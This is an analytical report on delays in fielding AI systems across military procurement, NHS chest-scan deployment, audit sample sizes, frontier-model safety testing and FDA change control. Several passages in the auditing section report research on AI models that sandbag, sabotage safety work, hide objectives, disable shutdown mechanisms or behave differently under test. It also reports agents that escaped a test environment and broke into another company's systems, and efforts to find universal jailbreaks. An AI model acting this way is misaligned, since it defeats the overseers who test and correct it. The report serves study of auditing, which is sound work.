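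But the software started later than the drones. *Pentagon's Replicator effort will focus on software next* (Albon, 2024) reports that officials described connecting the systems as the next focus only in February 2024, after choosing the first hardware. In November 2024, nine months before the deadline, the Pentagon chose seven companies to supply software for autonomy and command. Some of this delay may have been unavoidable, since engineers need to know which drones they are connecting, but they could have started on a common way of sending orders and receiving positions before the Pentagon had chosen every drone.

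More than three years after Replicator began, the military can still buy drones in quantity faster than it can get different kinds to work together. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that in 2026 the military delivered more than 1,300 attack drones and over 100 uncrewed vessels to Central Command, which covers the Middle East. In November 2026 it was still running a competition for software that would let one operator control a mixed fleet. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the competition opened in January 2026 with up to $100 million in prizes, and that companies drop out if they fail a round.

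Users also find faults that appear only after they receive the equipment. Around May 2025, an Army brigade commander visited Allen's office and praised the drones as some of his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

### Why major weapons take longer

Even Replicator was quick by the standards of American weapons programmes. According to GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2024), the average time for major programmes to deliver a capability had increased from 8 to 11 years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the expected average at just over 12 years. This is the time from the start of a programme to "initial operational capability", which usually means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it.

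| Major programmes | Number | Average time from start to initial capability |
|---|---|---|
| Already reached initial capability | 43 | 132 months |
| Still working towards it, with a published date | 17 | 149 months (expected) |
| No reported date, or a classified one | 15 | Unknown |

The expected times are likely to rise because some programmes have postponed tests and production decisions without moving the delivery dates that depend on them.

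These 12 years can't fairly be compared directly with Maven's eight months, because major programmes include submarines and aircraft carriers, and initial capability is a more demanding milestone than first use in combat trials. Still, there are good reasons for software on existing equipment to arrive sooner. A new aircraft needs a design, a production line, spare parts and trained mechanics before a squadron can use it. Maven needed none of these, because the aircraft was already flying and sending back video. The team could also replace a poorly performing version of the software in the next sprint, whereas fixing a mistake in a ship's design may require cutting steel again.

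GAO describes most major weapon programmes as linear, meaning that officials fix the cost, schedule and performance at the start and then develop the whole weapon to match. It recommends delivering a small useful version first and improving it with feedback from users. The services' rules for buying software already follow this approach fully, but GAO did not find that their rules for buying other kinds of system do.

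Immature technology causes further delay. The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes and proven equipment, and programmes are supposed to complete it within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with technology that was not ready. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years.

Software can be just as slow when a programme is large and linear. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and over $7 billion on a new ground control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. GAO had found in 2019 that the programme was not acting on users' feedback and had a growing list of unresolved problems. Maven's speed therefore probably owed more to its narrow task and the equipment already in place than to its being software.

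War seems to shorten the cycle further. Allen, who worked on Ukrainian issues before joining Replicator, said that Ukrainian forces released software updates in days or weeks, compared with months or years at the Pentagon. This is one American official's impression, and it covers updates to software already in use, not the time needed to get a new AI module to a unit. Allen also did not say which checks, if any, the Ukrainians skipped. Ukraine may move faster because it uses up cheap drones so quickly that a faulty version does not stay in service for long, or because a unit under attack loses more by waiting than by trying an update that might fail. Neither reason would justify the same pace for a system that an organisation expects to keep for years.

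### Chest scans in English hospitals

The best-documented case is a £21 million programme to introduce AI tools that help hospital staff read chest X-rays and CT scans. NHS England, which runs England's public health service, launched it in July 2023. It covered 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts, which run general hospitals, in 12 regional networks. A study led from University College London, *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), followed ten of the networks. The researchers interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

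NHS England expected networks to agree contracts by November 2023 and hospitals to start using the tools in December. The researchers studied three networks in depth:

| | Contract signed | Tools in clinical use | From contract to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | November 2023 | From December 2023 | About 1 month |
| First network | March 2024 | September to December 2024 | 6 to 9 months |
| Second network | May 2024 | July to December 2024 | 2 to 7 months |
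| Third network | September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 months |

Across the whole programme, 42 of the 66 trusts (64%) were not yet using the tools in November 2024. By June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, 23 (35%) were still not using them.

The contracts were late for several reasons. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some members of the selection panels did not feel confident judging them. Bidders sent large amounts of technical material but rarely adapted their plans to the hospitals' computer systems. Every network had to answer queries from losing bidders, some of whom made legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign for their trusts, so some appointed a lead trust to handle the contract, while in others each trust signed its own. These arrangements added several weeks.

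After the contract, much of the work had to be repeated in each trust. Hospitals keep scans in one system and manage radiology appointments and reports in another, and both systems vary between trusts. One network had already standardised its systems, so it could set up the AI once for all its trusts. Another took the opportunity to move its trusts to a common image store, which delayed the AI tool but should make later ones easier to install.

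Approval procedures varied too. Each trust had its own forms for data protection and patient safety, and many would not or could not accept another trust's format. Some committees met rarely, so finished paperwork had to wait for the next meeting. In one case, approval came sooner because a trust's safety officer joined an extended project meeting and assessed the hazard documents there. Simple measures like this may save more time than faster engineering.

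Hospitals also had to change how people worked. Staff had to finish their own reading of a scan before looking at the AI's result, and their judgement took precedence. One network used labels such as "critical" and "high" to decide which scans radiologists read first. Most networks trained a few "super users" who then taught their colleagues. At one site, the scan system could not limit access for individual users, so someone untrained might open the AI's results. Staff there decided to keep a training log, though they recognised that this would be harder in an emergency department, where more people use the system and they change more often.

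All this fell on staff who were already busy, especially in winter. Interviewees said that trusts with a dedicated project manager made better progress. Elsewhere, clinicians arranged the meetings and chased the approvals on top of their normal duties. NHS England also required data on performance before the tools arrived and held back funds until it received the data. Seven networks had trouble supplying these figures quickly, often because staff had to combine records from several systems.

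The study probably understates the difficulties somewhat. One of the two networks that declined to take part was having extensive trouble introducing its tools. The researchers also spoke to only a few people in each organisation, mostly those closely involved in the programme, who may have viewed it more favourably than their colleagues did. But NHS England chose an ambitious timetable, so some of the delay reflects an unrealistic plan rather than slow work.

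### Is integration usually the bottleneck?

People who install AI systems often argue that the model rarely causes delays, and the NHS evidence supports this fairly strongly. Only two of the sixteen suppliers that bid in the networks studied won contracts, yet hospitals using their products went live many months apart. Differences in model quality are therefore unlikely to explain much of the variation in timing.

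Integration may not explain the delays either. In the first network, the earliest sites went live nine months behind plan, and four of those months came before anyone signed the contract. In the second, contracting accounts for six of the seven months' delay, and in the third for ten of thirteen. Three networks are a small sample, and the hospitals may have done some preparation while they waited, but a hospital that improved only its technical integration would have saved less time than is usually claimed.

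Security can take longer than either. Stanley said that choosing a vendor for some Pentagon purchases now takes days instead of months, but an authorisation to operate can take up to 18 months. Security was also the slowest part of the logistics command's work. The evidence therefore supports the claim about integration less well than the broader claim that the work around the model usually takes longer than getting a good enough model.

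Even the broader claim has a selection problem. The NHS suppliers had to show that they met the medical devices regulator's requirements before they could bid, which should have kept many poor products out of the study. The tools also only advised staff who had already read the scan. If hospitals had wanted the AI to report scans by itself, accuracy might well have been the main obstacle. More generally, studies of systems that reach users will tend to find good models and difficult integration, because projects with bad models stop earlier.

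Officials managing some of the most sophisticated AI systems in GAO's sample said the quality of a vendor's services affects results more than the quality of its algorithms. They were talking about performance rather than delay, and had already chosen vendors whose algorithms were presumably adequate. Some also thought the government should prioritize owning its data over acquiring algorithms. This fits Courtney's sonar example, in which poor results in a new setting would look like a fault in the model, but the remedy is better local data.

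One test of what is delaying a system is whether a much better model, available immediately, would bring the date forward. It would have done little for an English trust waiting for a committee to meet, or for a Marine unit without a licence. It might have helped Replicator a good deal, because the Pentagon lacked software that could direct many different drones at once, and better connections to the existing command systems could not have supplied it.

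## Testing and auditing before use

The logistics command has a month to audit its summarising tool on real documents after connecting it. Whether that is long enough depends on the error rate the command wants to test for. If the tool makes a serious mistake in one summary out of 20, the auditors will probably see several on the first morning. Showing that it makes serious mistakes in fewer than one summary in 10,000 could take them seven months.

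### What auditors need before they start

Auditors first need access to the system. With black-box access, they can send it documents and read its answers, as any user could. With white-box access, they can also see the numbers the model calculates while producing an answer. AI companies are reluctant to grant white-box access because it could expose trade secrets or private data.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much auditors gain from deeper access to a model. The study used small neural networks as stand-in auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the model's internals it could see. For estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing the internals. Seeing the internals was decisive for catching a developer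 who had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input. For detecting lies told by language models, seeing one internal layer was crucial, but seeing more layers added little.

The first two experiments used small models built for the experiments, so they are only a rough guide to auditing a large commercial system. Still, they suggest that an organisation without white-box access can partly make up for it with more test data, if it is measuring ordinary errors and not looking for deception.

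The auditors also need a pass mark that everyone reads the same way. The command wants no more than one summary in 200 to leave out a hazardous-goods warning. Suppose one document in 20 contains such a warning. A tool that drops a tenth of all warnings would produce one bad summary in 200 and pass. The command presumably meant one in 200 of the documents that contain a warning, which is a much stricter standard and requires different test documents.

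GAO advises that test data should be large enough to give statistically meaningful results and should represent the data as a whole. Someone also has to establish the right answers before the auditors can grade anything. For the command, a person who knows the rules on dangerous goods has to read each document and list its warnings. A grader without that knowledge may not notice when a summary presents a mandatory precaution as a suggestion.

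In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that, after 90 minutes per case, qualified human auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged AI safety research from honest work.

The organisation under audit may also limit the questions auditors can investigate. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. They also said OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. Six days may have been enough to answer the agreed questions, but it left little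 time to pursue anything unexpected.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of cases. The chance that *n* independent cases all come out clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To get a 95% upper bound, the auditors look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If auditors test n cases and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Auditors therefore need 3,000 cases with no failures to be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000, and 30,000 for one in 10,000. If a team of experts can grade 200 cases a day, the first audit takes 15 working days and the second takes 150.

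| Length of audit | Cases graded | Upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200 | 1 in 67 |
| 1 week | 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 1 month (21 working days) | 4,200 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 year (250 working days) | 50,000 | 1 in 16,700 |

Testing against the command's stricter criterion of one missed warning in 200 requires about 600 documents that contain warnings, with no warnings missed. Experts could grade them in three days, but only 20 such documents arrive each day, so collecting 600 new ones would take a month. Using archived documents would avoid that wait, if the forms have not changed much since they were filed.

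A longer audit delays the first users only if it extends the critical path. An audit of 15 working days fits into the month that the command has set aside. An audit of 150 working days takes about seven months, and the first users would get the tool five months later than planned:

time to field = 6 + max(5, 3 + 7, 2) + 1 = 17 months

These are the best cases, because they assume that nothing fails. A tool with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, a tenth of a pass mark of one in 1,000, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 cases. The auditors can allow for this by planning a larger test from the start. If they test 4,750 cases and permit one failure, they can still show a rate below one in 1,000, and the same tool has a 92% chance of passing. The audit then takes 24 working days instead of 15.

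Many published AI evaluations are far smaller. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) reports a pilot in which three models each attempted a security-testing task 18 times. GPT-4o, by then an old model, failed 39% of its attempts, with a 95% interval of 20% to 61%. The other two models completed every run, but 18 runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of about 15%.

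### When software can do the grading

Automated grading helps most when the right answer is easy to check, such as whether a warning code in the document also appears in the summary. Suppose a program grades 30,000 summaries overnight and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. The experts can then review about 300 summaries in a day and a half, instead of spending 150 days on all 30,000.

The saving depends on how many real failures the program misses. If it misses half of them, a clean result from 30,000 summaries is no stronger evidence than a clean result from 15,000 checked by a program that misses none. The experts can measure this by planting errors in summaries and counting how many the program finds. If it catches all 60 planted errors, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of errors of that kind, though it may still miss errors that nobody thought to plant.

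With the grading automated, the supply of documents may become the bottleneck. At 400 documents a day, the command receives 30,000 in 75 days.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that designs, runs and analyses a test for whatever behaviour a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its test correctly separated models with a planted behaviour from models without it, and most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. Such an agent could shorten both an audit and the preparation for it.

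### When test cases do not represent real use

The 3/n rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble real work. A thousand copies of the same form that differ only in their dates are not independent, and count as closer to one case than to a thousand. If the command takes all 3,000 test documents from one depot in July, it learns little about how the system handles documents from other depots or for winter cargo.

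The same problem arises when an AI model audits another model. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an automated auditor runs each model 20 times over several invented scenarios, and another model grades the results from 1 to 10. In one scenario, a model can disable a mechanism that could shut it down. One model had a rate of 0.3 for unauthorised persistence, but every violation came from a single scenario. This shows that something in that scenario triggers the behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model would do this elsewhere. More runs of the same scenarios would not strengthen that evidence.

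A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* have measured how easily audit conversations can be told apart from real ones, and whether giving the auditor material from real deployments makes this harder. Ordinary users also do things that testers did not think of, which is one reason OpenAI's tests could miss a fault in GPT-4o in 2025.

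The command can avoid much of this by running its tool on each day's documents while the clerks carry on as before and nobody relies on the summaries. The test cases are then real and current. Collecting 3,000 of them takes eight days, and the command can grade the summaries against the clerks' notes. It still can't see how the clerks will behave once they trust the tool and stop reading the originals.

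### Searching for a hidden objective

Counting failures works when auditors know what a failure looks like. Sometimes they are looking for something nobody has described, such as a hidden aim that a model acquired in training. Researchers study this by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly. Reward models are programs that grade a model's answers during training, and they make systematic errors that a model can exploit. Four teams had three days to investigate the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send it questions did not. Because only one team lacked that access, the experiment can't show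 how much of the difference came from access rather than skill or luck.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, with worse results, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. Another team, of three or four people, had to work out which. It had 160 person-hours, about a week's work for four people, and classified one model correctly. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than guessing. It did not have time to try retraining on every model and task, and later analysis suggested that the missing checks would probably have corrected two more answers.

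*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which a researcher at Anthropic audited five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The researcher classified all five correctly in two hours. This covers only the human part of the audit, because an AI agent had first held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, starting from about 700 different instructions.

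The AISI team spent 48 person-hours per model and the Anthropic researcher spent 24 minutes. The researcher probably needed less time mainly because the saboteurs made no attempt to hide. Some wrote down their intention to cause damage, whereas AISI's red team had designed its models to defeat the auditors. How long this kind of audit takes therefore depends heavily on how well the model conceals the problem, which the auditors don't know when they agree the schedule.

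The researcher was also necessary, because the agent working alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged suspicious conversations with the other two but left them out of its summary, and the average scores hid them among many conversations with milder problems. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

Other experiments have measured what agents can do by themselves. An agent that Anthropic built found the hidden objective from the experiment by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts. When the company ran many copies at once and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. This uses more computing power but little extra time. A different agent, built to search broadly, found seven out of ten planted behaviours, though people had to review the many conversations it produced.

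Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models and 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Their agent could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with its best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the model did not do as well, although white-box access had seemed useful to the human teams. The agent often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

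The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a newer one would probably find more. But a method that finds 58% of planted behaviours gives a clean report 42% of the time when a behaviour is present. If the command used such an agent and it found nothing, that would be weak evidence that nothing was there. Running it again would help only to the extent that it missed different things each time.

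### How long companies test frontier models

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week for safety checks on new models. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. These accounts come from a few testers and don't fully document what the company did. Automated testing had also improved since GPT-4.

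The best-documented recent case is Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with added safeguards against uses such as planning cyberattacks. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to get round these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company doubled the number of people working on the problem in the final month before launch by moving staff from other teams.

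Testers can complete thousands of hours of work in a few weeks. For example, 25 people working 40 hours a week would reach 4,000 hours in four weeks. Anthropic had released an earlier model of the same class, Mythos Preview, to a small group in April, roughly six to ten weeks before the public release.

The testers were mainly looking for a "universal jailbreak", a way of talking to the model as if its safeguards did not exist. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outsiders competing for rewards found none in over 1,000 hours. If testers are equally likely to find one in any hour, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one universal jailbreak for every 333 hours of similar effort. A thousand equally skilled people trying for an hour each after the launch could therefore expect to find up to three. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what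 Anthropic calls a brief initial testing window, which suggests that the testers' skill can matter more than the number of hours.

Within three days of the launch, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a narrower method of getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government's own testers later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The episode is therefore not good evidence of careless testing, though it does show that thousands of hours of testing before a launch can miss a method that an outsider reports within days.

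Tests of what a model can do must be interpreted differently from tests of how often it fails. One success is enough to show that a model can carry out a cyberattack, but even a hundred failures may not show that it can't, because the testers may have used it badly. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. The company says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out. This allows a test to end on time without a clear answer, but the model is then subject to stricter safeguards.

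### Government access and outside auditors

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026 gave US agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable models. The order rules out a mandatory licence. Under the scheme, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which could be well before they release it to the public.

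The length was a compromise. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If the government's testers also graded 200 cases a day, 14 days would let them show a failure rate below one in 670, 30 days below one in 1,400 and 90 days below one in 4,300. These differences are modest, and extra time is probably worth more for open-ended attempts to misuse a model, because testers may need weeks to develop a good idea.

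Access also depends on the company's willingness to grant it. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5 but kept its successor, Mythos 5.1, out of British pre-release testing.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

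This gives the companies 93 days from signing the accord to hiring an auditor, but neither deadline is for a finished audit. The auditors may be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check. That could be useful if they help write the standards, but they would then be partly judging their own work. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the administration's AI task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify the results, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

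### How the US military tests AI

The Pentagon divides testing into two stages. In developmental testing, the programme and its contractor check whether a system meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots use it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for realistic testing of both kinds. For major programmes, a separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the plans for operational testing and reports the results to Congress.

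Large samples take a long time to collect in physical trials. If a unit flew ten test sorties a day with a drone that recognises vehicles, it would need 300 flying days without a mistake to show an error rate below one in 1,000 sorties. Weather or an opponent's new camouflage could make the early flights out of date before the trial ended. Testers therefore rely heavily on recorded images and simulation, and use the flights to check whether the simulation matches reality. For a tool that reads documents, like the logistics command's, they can collect thousands of realistic cases without field trials.

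In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The office had 94 staff, according to MIT Technology Review, so the order cut its staff by about half. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

A smaller Pentagon test office may speed programmes up by asking for fewer tests, or delay them by taking longer to review each plan. FedRAMP sped up by narrowing its review and putting more people on it, whereas the Pentagon has narrowed the office's work and cut its staff. The military services still have their own test organisations, so the office's headcount is a poor guide to how many people test any particular system. But testing AI weapons requires people who understand both statistics and the weapon, and they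 are hard to replace.

### Fixed windows and open-ended audits

Developers usually prefer a fixed window because they can plan a release around it. It also makes auditors choose the most important checks first, and it limits how long a useful system, or a fix for a faulty one, has to wait. A fixed window has few drawbacks for measuring a known kind of failure, as long as the auditors work out beforehand how many cases they need.

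The case for more time is strongest when auditors are searching for something unknown. The AISI team ran out of time with useful checks still to do, and the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that some dangerous capabilities take months to find. But extra time may not produce an answer, because nobody can say when a search for a hidden objective is complete. A company that has to wait for an audit with no end date also has good reason to give the auditors less access next time.

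Open-ended audits can also make a system look more reliable than it is. Suppose the command's auditors continue until they have seen 3,000 clean cases in a row, restarting the count after every failure. A tool that fails once in 1,000 cases has only a 5% chance of passing at the first attempt. But if the auditors carry on, it will eventually pass, after about 19,000 cases on average, or 96 working days, even though it has not improved.

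It therefore seems best to fix the questions and the number of cases in advance, and to let the end date move only for reasons that both sides have agreed. The command could give the auditors three weeks to count the tool's errors and one week to try to break it however they like. If they found a serious failure that they couldn't explain, they would get another two weeks, after which a named official would have to decide whether to accept the tool with the failure still unexplained. Most of the preparation can happen earlier. The AISI team had already built and tried out most of its methods before it received the models, which is when its hours began.

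## Changing the model in a system already approved

The logistics command's auditors tested one model on one collection of documents, and their results may not hold for a different model or different documents. Both are likely to change. A supplier that hosts the model can replace the version its customers are using, or announce that it will retire it. If the command hosts the model itself, the model file stays the same, but a shipping company may redesign its notices or a new ally may send forms in another language. Engineers call this data shift. It also occurs underwater. Latent AI, which supplies software to the US Navy, quotes an official of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) as saying that the sea floor in the Red Sea looks different from the one off Hawaii.

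An approved system can also become outdated without changing, because a better model comes out. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September 2026 that the leading supplier changes every month and perhaps every week, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has complained that security authorisation can take so long that a model is out of date before anyone uses it, according to ExecutiveGov.

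### How much to repeat

After each change, the command has to decide how much of the original approval to repeat. It can treat the system as new, or repeat only the tests whose results the change could affect. Before any change, it can also agree with the approving officials that certain kinds of change may go ahead once they pass certain tests.

Suppose the supplier releases a new model every 13 weeks, and the command starts work on each one on the day it comes out. With invented durations, the choice looks like this:

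| Arrangement | What the command repeats | Duration | Time on the latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-approval | Security authorisation (8 weeks), then the audit (4 weeks) | 12 weeks | 1 week in 13 |
| Limited repeat tests | The audit's main criteria and a short security check | 3 weeks | 10 weeks in 13 |
| Approval in advance | Only the tests in the agreed plan | 1 week | 12 weeks in 13 |

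The shorter arrangements depend on someone judging correctly what a change could affect. This is fairly easy for a new login page, which doesn't affect the summaries, but much harder for a new model, which writes all of them. If the new model runs on the same servers with the same permissions, the command can probably skip most of the security work, but it would be unwise to skip the audit.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

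The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has published detailed guidance on approving changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and FDA (2025) reissued the guidance the following August with the same three parts:

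- The **description of modifications** lists a limited number of specific changes and their expected effect on performance. It also states how often updates will come, whether people or software will make them, and whether every device will get the same ones.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes pass marks fixed in advance. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.
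- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

For example, the maker of a hypothetical tool that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays could plan to retrain it on more X-rays of the same kind, have it accept images from another brand of scanner, or add the patient's age as an input. The maker could not use the plan to make it look for tumours, because changes under a plan have to stay within the device's intended use.

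If the retrained model misses a pass mark, the maker can't release it under the plan and would probably need a new submission. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission too.

The FDA also limits how far devices can drift through a series of changes it has not reviewed. Most AI devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version of the existing one that preceded any changes under the plan.

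Under a plan, the manufacturer no longer needs the FDA to review each change but still has to test it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share without the disease that it rules out). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the manufacturer had to check that the new version was no worse than the original for particular groups of patients.

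*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The FDA didn't finish its guidance until that December, so the share may have risen since. But a plan requires a manufacturer to predict what it will want to change. This is difficult if its product uses another company's general-purpose model, because the manufacturer doesn't train the next version and may know little about the data behind it.

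### Continuous authorisation in US defence

The Pentagon's continuous authorisation to operate applies a similar idea to security. Under an ordinary authorisation, a large change can require another decision. Under a continuous one, the official approves the team and how it builds and releases software. A Pentagon memo of February 2022 set three conditions: the team must monitor its security controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and build its software through an approved process with automated checks.

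If the logistics command's engineers had this kind of authorisation, they could put a new model through automated checks that confirm where the file came from, scan it for malicious code and test that a clerk at one depot still can't read another depot's files. If it passed, they could install it the same day. This would remove the eight weeks of security work from the full re-approval. But none of these checks would show whether the new model leaves out hazardous-goods warnings, so the command would still need the four-week audit or a shorter version of it.

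Some changes would also fall outside the arrangement. If the command moved to a supplier that runs its model in a different cloud, documents would go to servers the official had never considered, and the team would probably need a new decision.

Approving a platform and letting people build on it can save even more work. In March 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Designer, a Google tool for making AI agents, to its chatbot platform GenAI.mil. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. Users can share them with their teams for immediate use (DefenseScoop, 2026). Staff built more than 103,000 in under five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). If a security officer spent one hour on each, the reviews would take about 50 people a year. Instead, the tool has one authorisation for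 sensitive unclassified work, and an official told Breaking Defense that it sets clear limits on what agents may do.

### Project AMMO: from months to days

The US Navy uses underwater drones to search for mines, and AI models on the drones help tell explosives from objects such as fish traps. In 2022 the Navy and the DIU began working on a faster way to update these models because of concerns that they were inaccurate and slow to adapt, according to Verdict. For the resulting Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), the DIU chose five companies to supply tools for tracking a model's performance, retraining it and sending it back to the drones.

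Part of the improvement came from the last step, installing the new model on the drone. gCaptain reports that the Navy can now send the model remotely when the drone surfaces, whereas crews used to take the drone out of the water.

The best-known result is a 97% cut in update time, from six months to a few days. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* traces it to a naval exercise in the fall of 2023. Two of the suppliers, Domino Data Lab and Latent AI, give their own figures.

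| Reported by | What they timed | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy and DIU, in Defense Daily | Model updates | 6 months | A few days | 97% |
| gCaptain | Deployment to drones | 6 months | Under a week | Over 96% |
| Domino Data Lab | Deployment to drones | 6 months | 6 days | 97% |
| Domino Data Lab | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days | 98% |
| Latent AI | Model updates | Months | Days | 94% (18 times faster) |

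The sources agree that an update now takes days. How long it took before is less certain, because Latent AI describes six months as the longest that retraining and updating could take, and a comparison with a typical update might show a smaller reduction. The Navy and the DIU were also reporting on their own project, and the suppliers have products to sell. None of these figures measures how many mines the updated models find.

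The Navy seems to have been satisfied, since in 2026 it signed a $99.7 million contract with Domino for similar work, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*. The work was intended for the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had mined. An update that takes six months is of little use if the minelayer can change its mines in a week.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

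In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon's AI office to agree a schedule with suppliers of much larger, general-purpose models so that it can deploy the latest ones within 30 days of their public release. He also made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, the Pentagon may now give more weight to how often a supplier updates its models. A company with a slightly better model could therefore lose to one that delivers new versions faster.

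The target period has a clear start, but Hegseth does not define deployment, so it is unclear when the period ends. The AI office could count a model as deployed when a few hundred people can open it on one unclassified network, or only when every command can use it.

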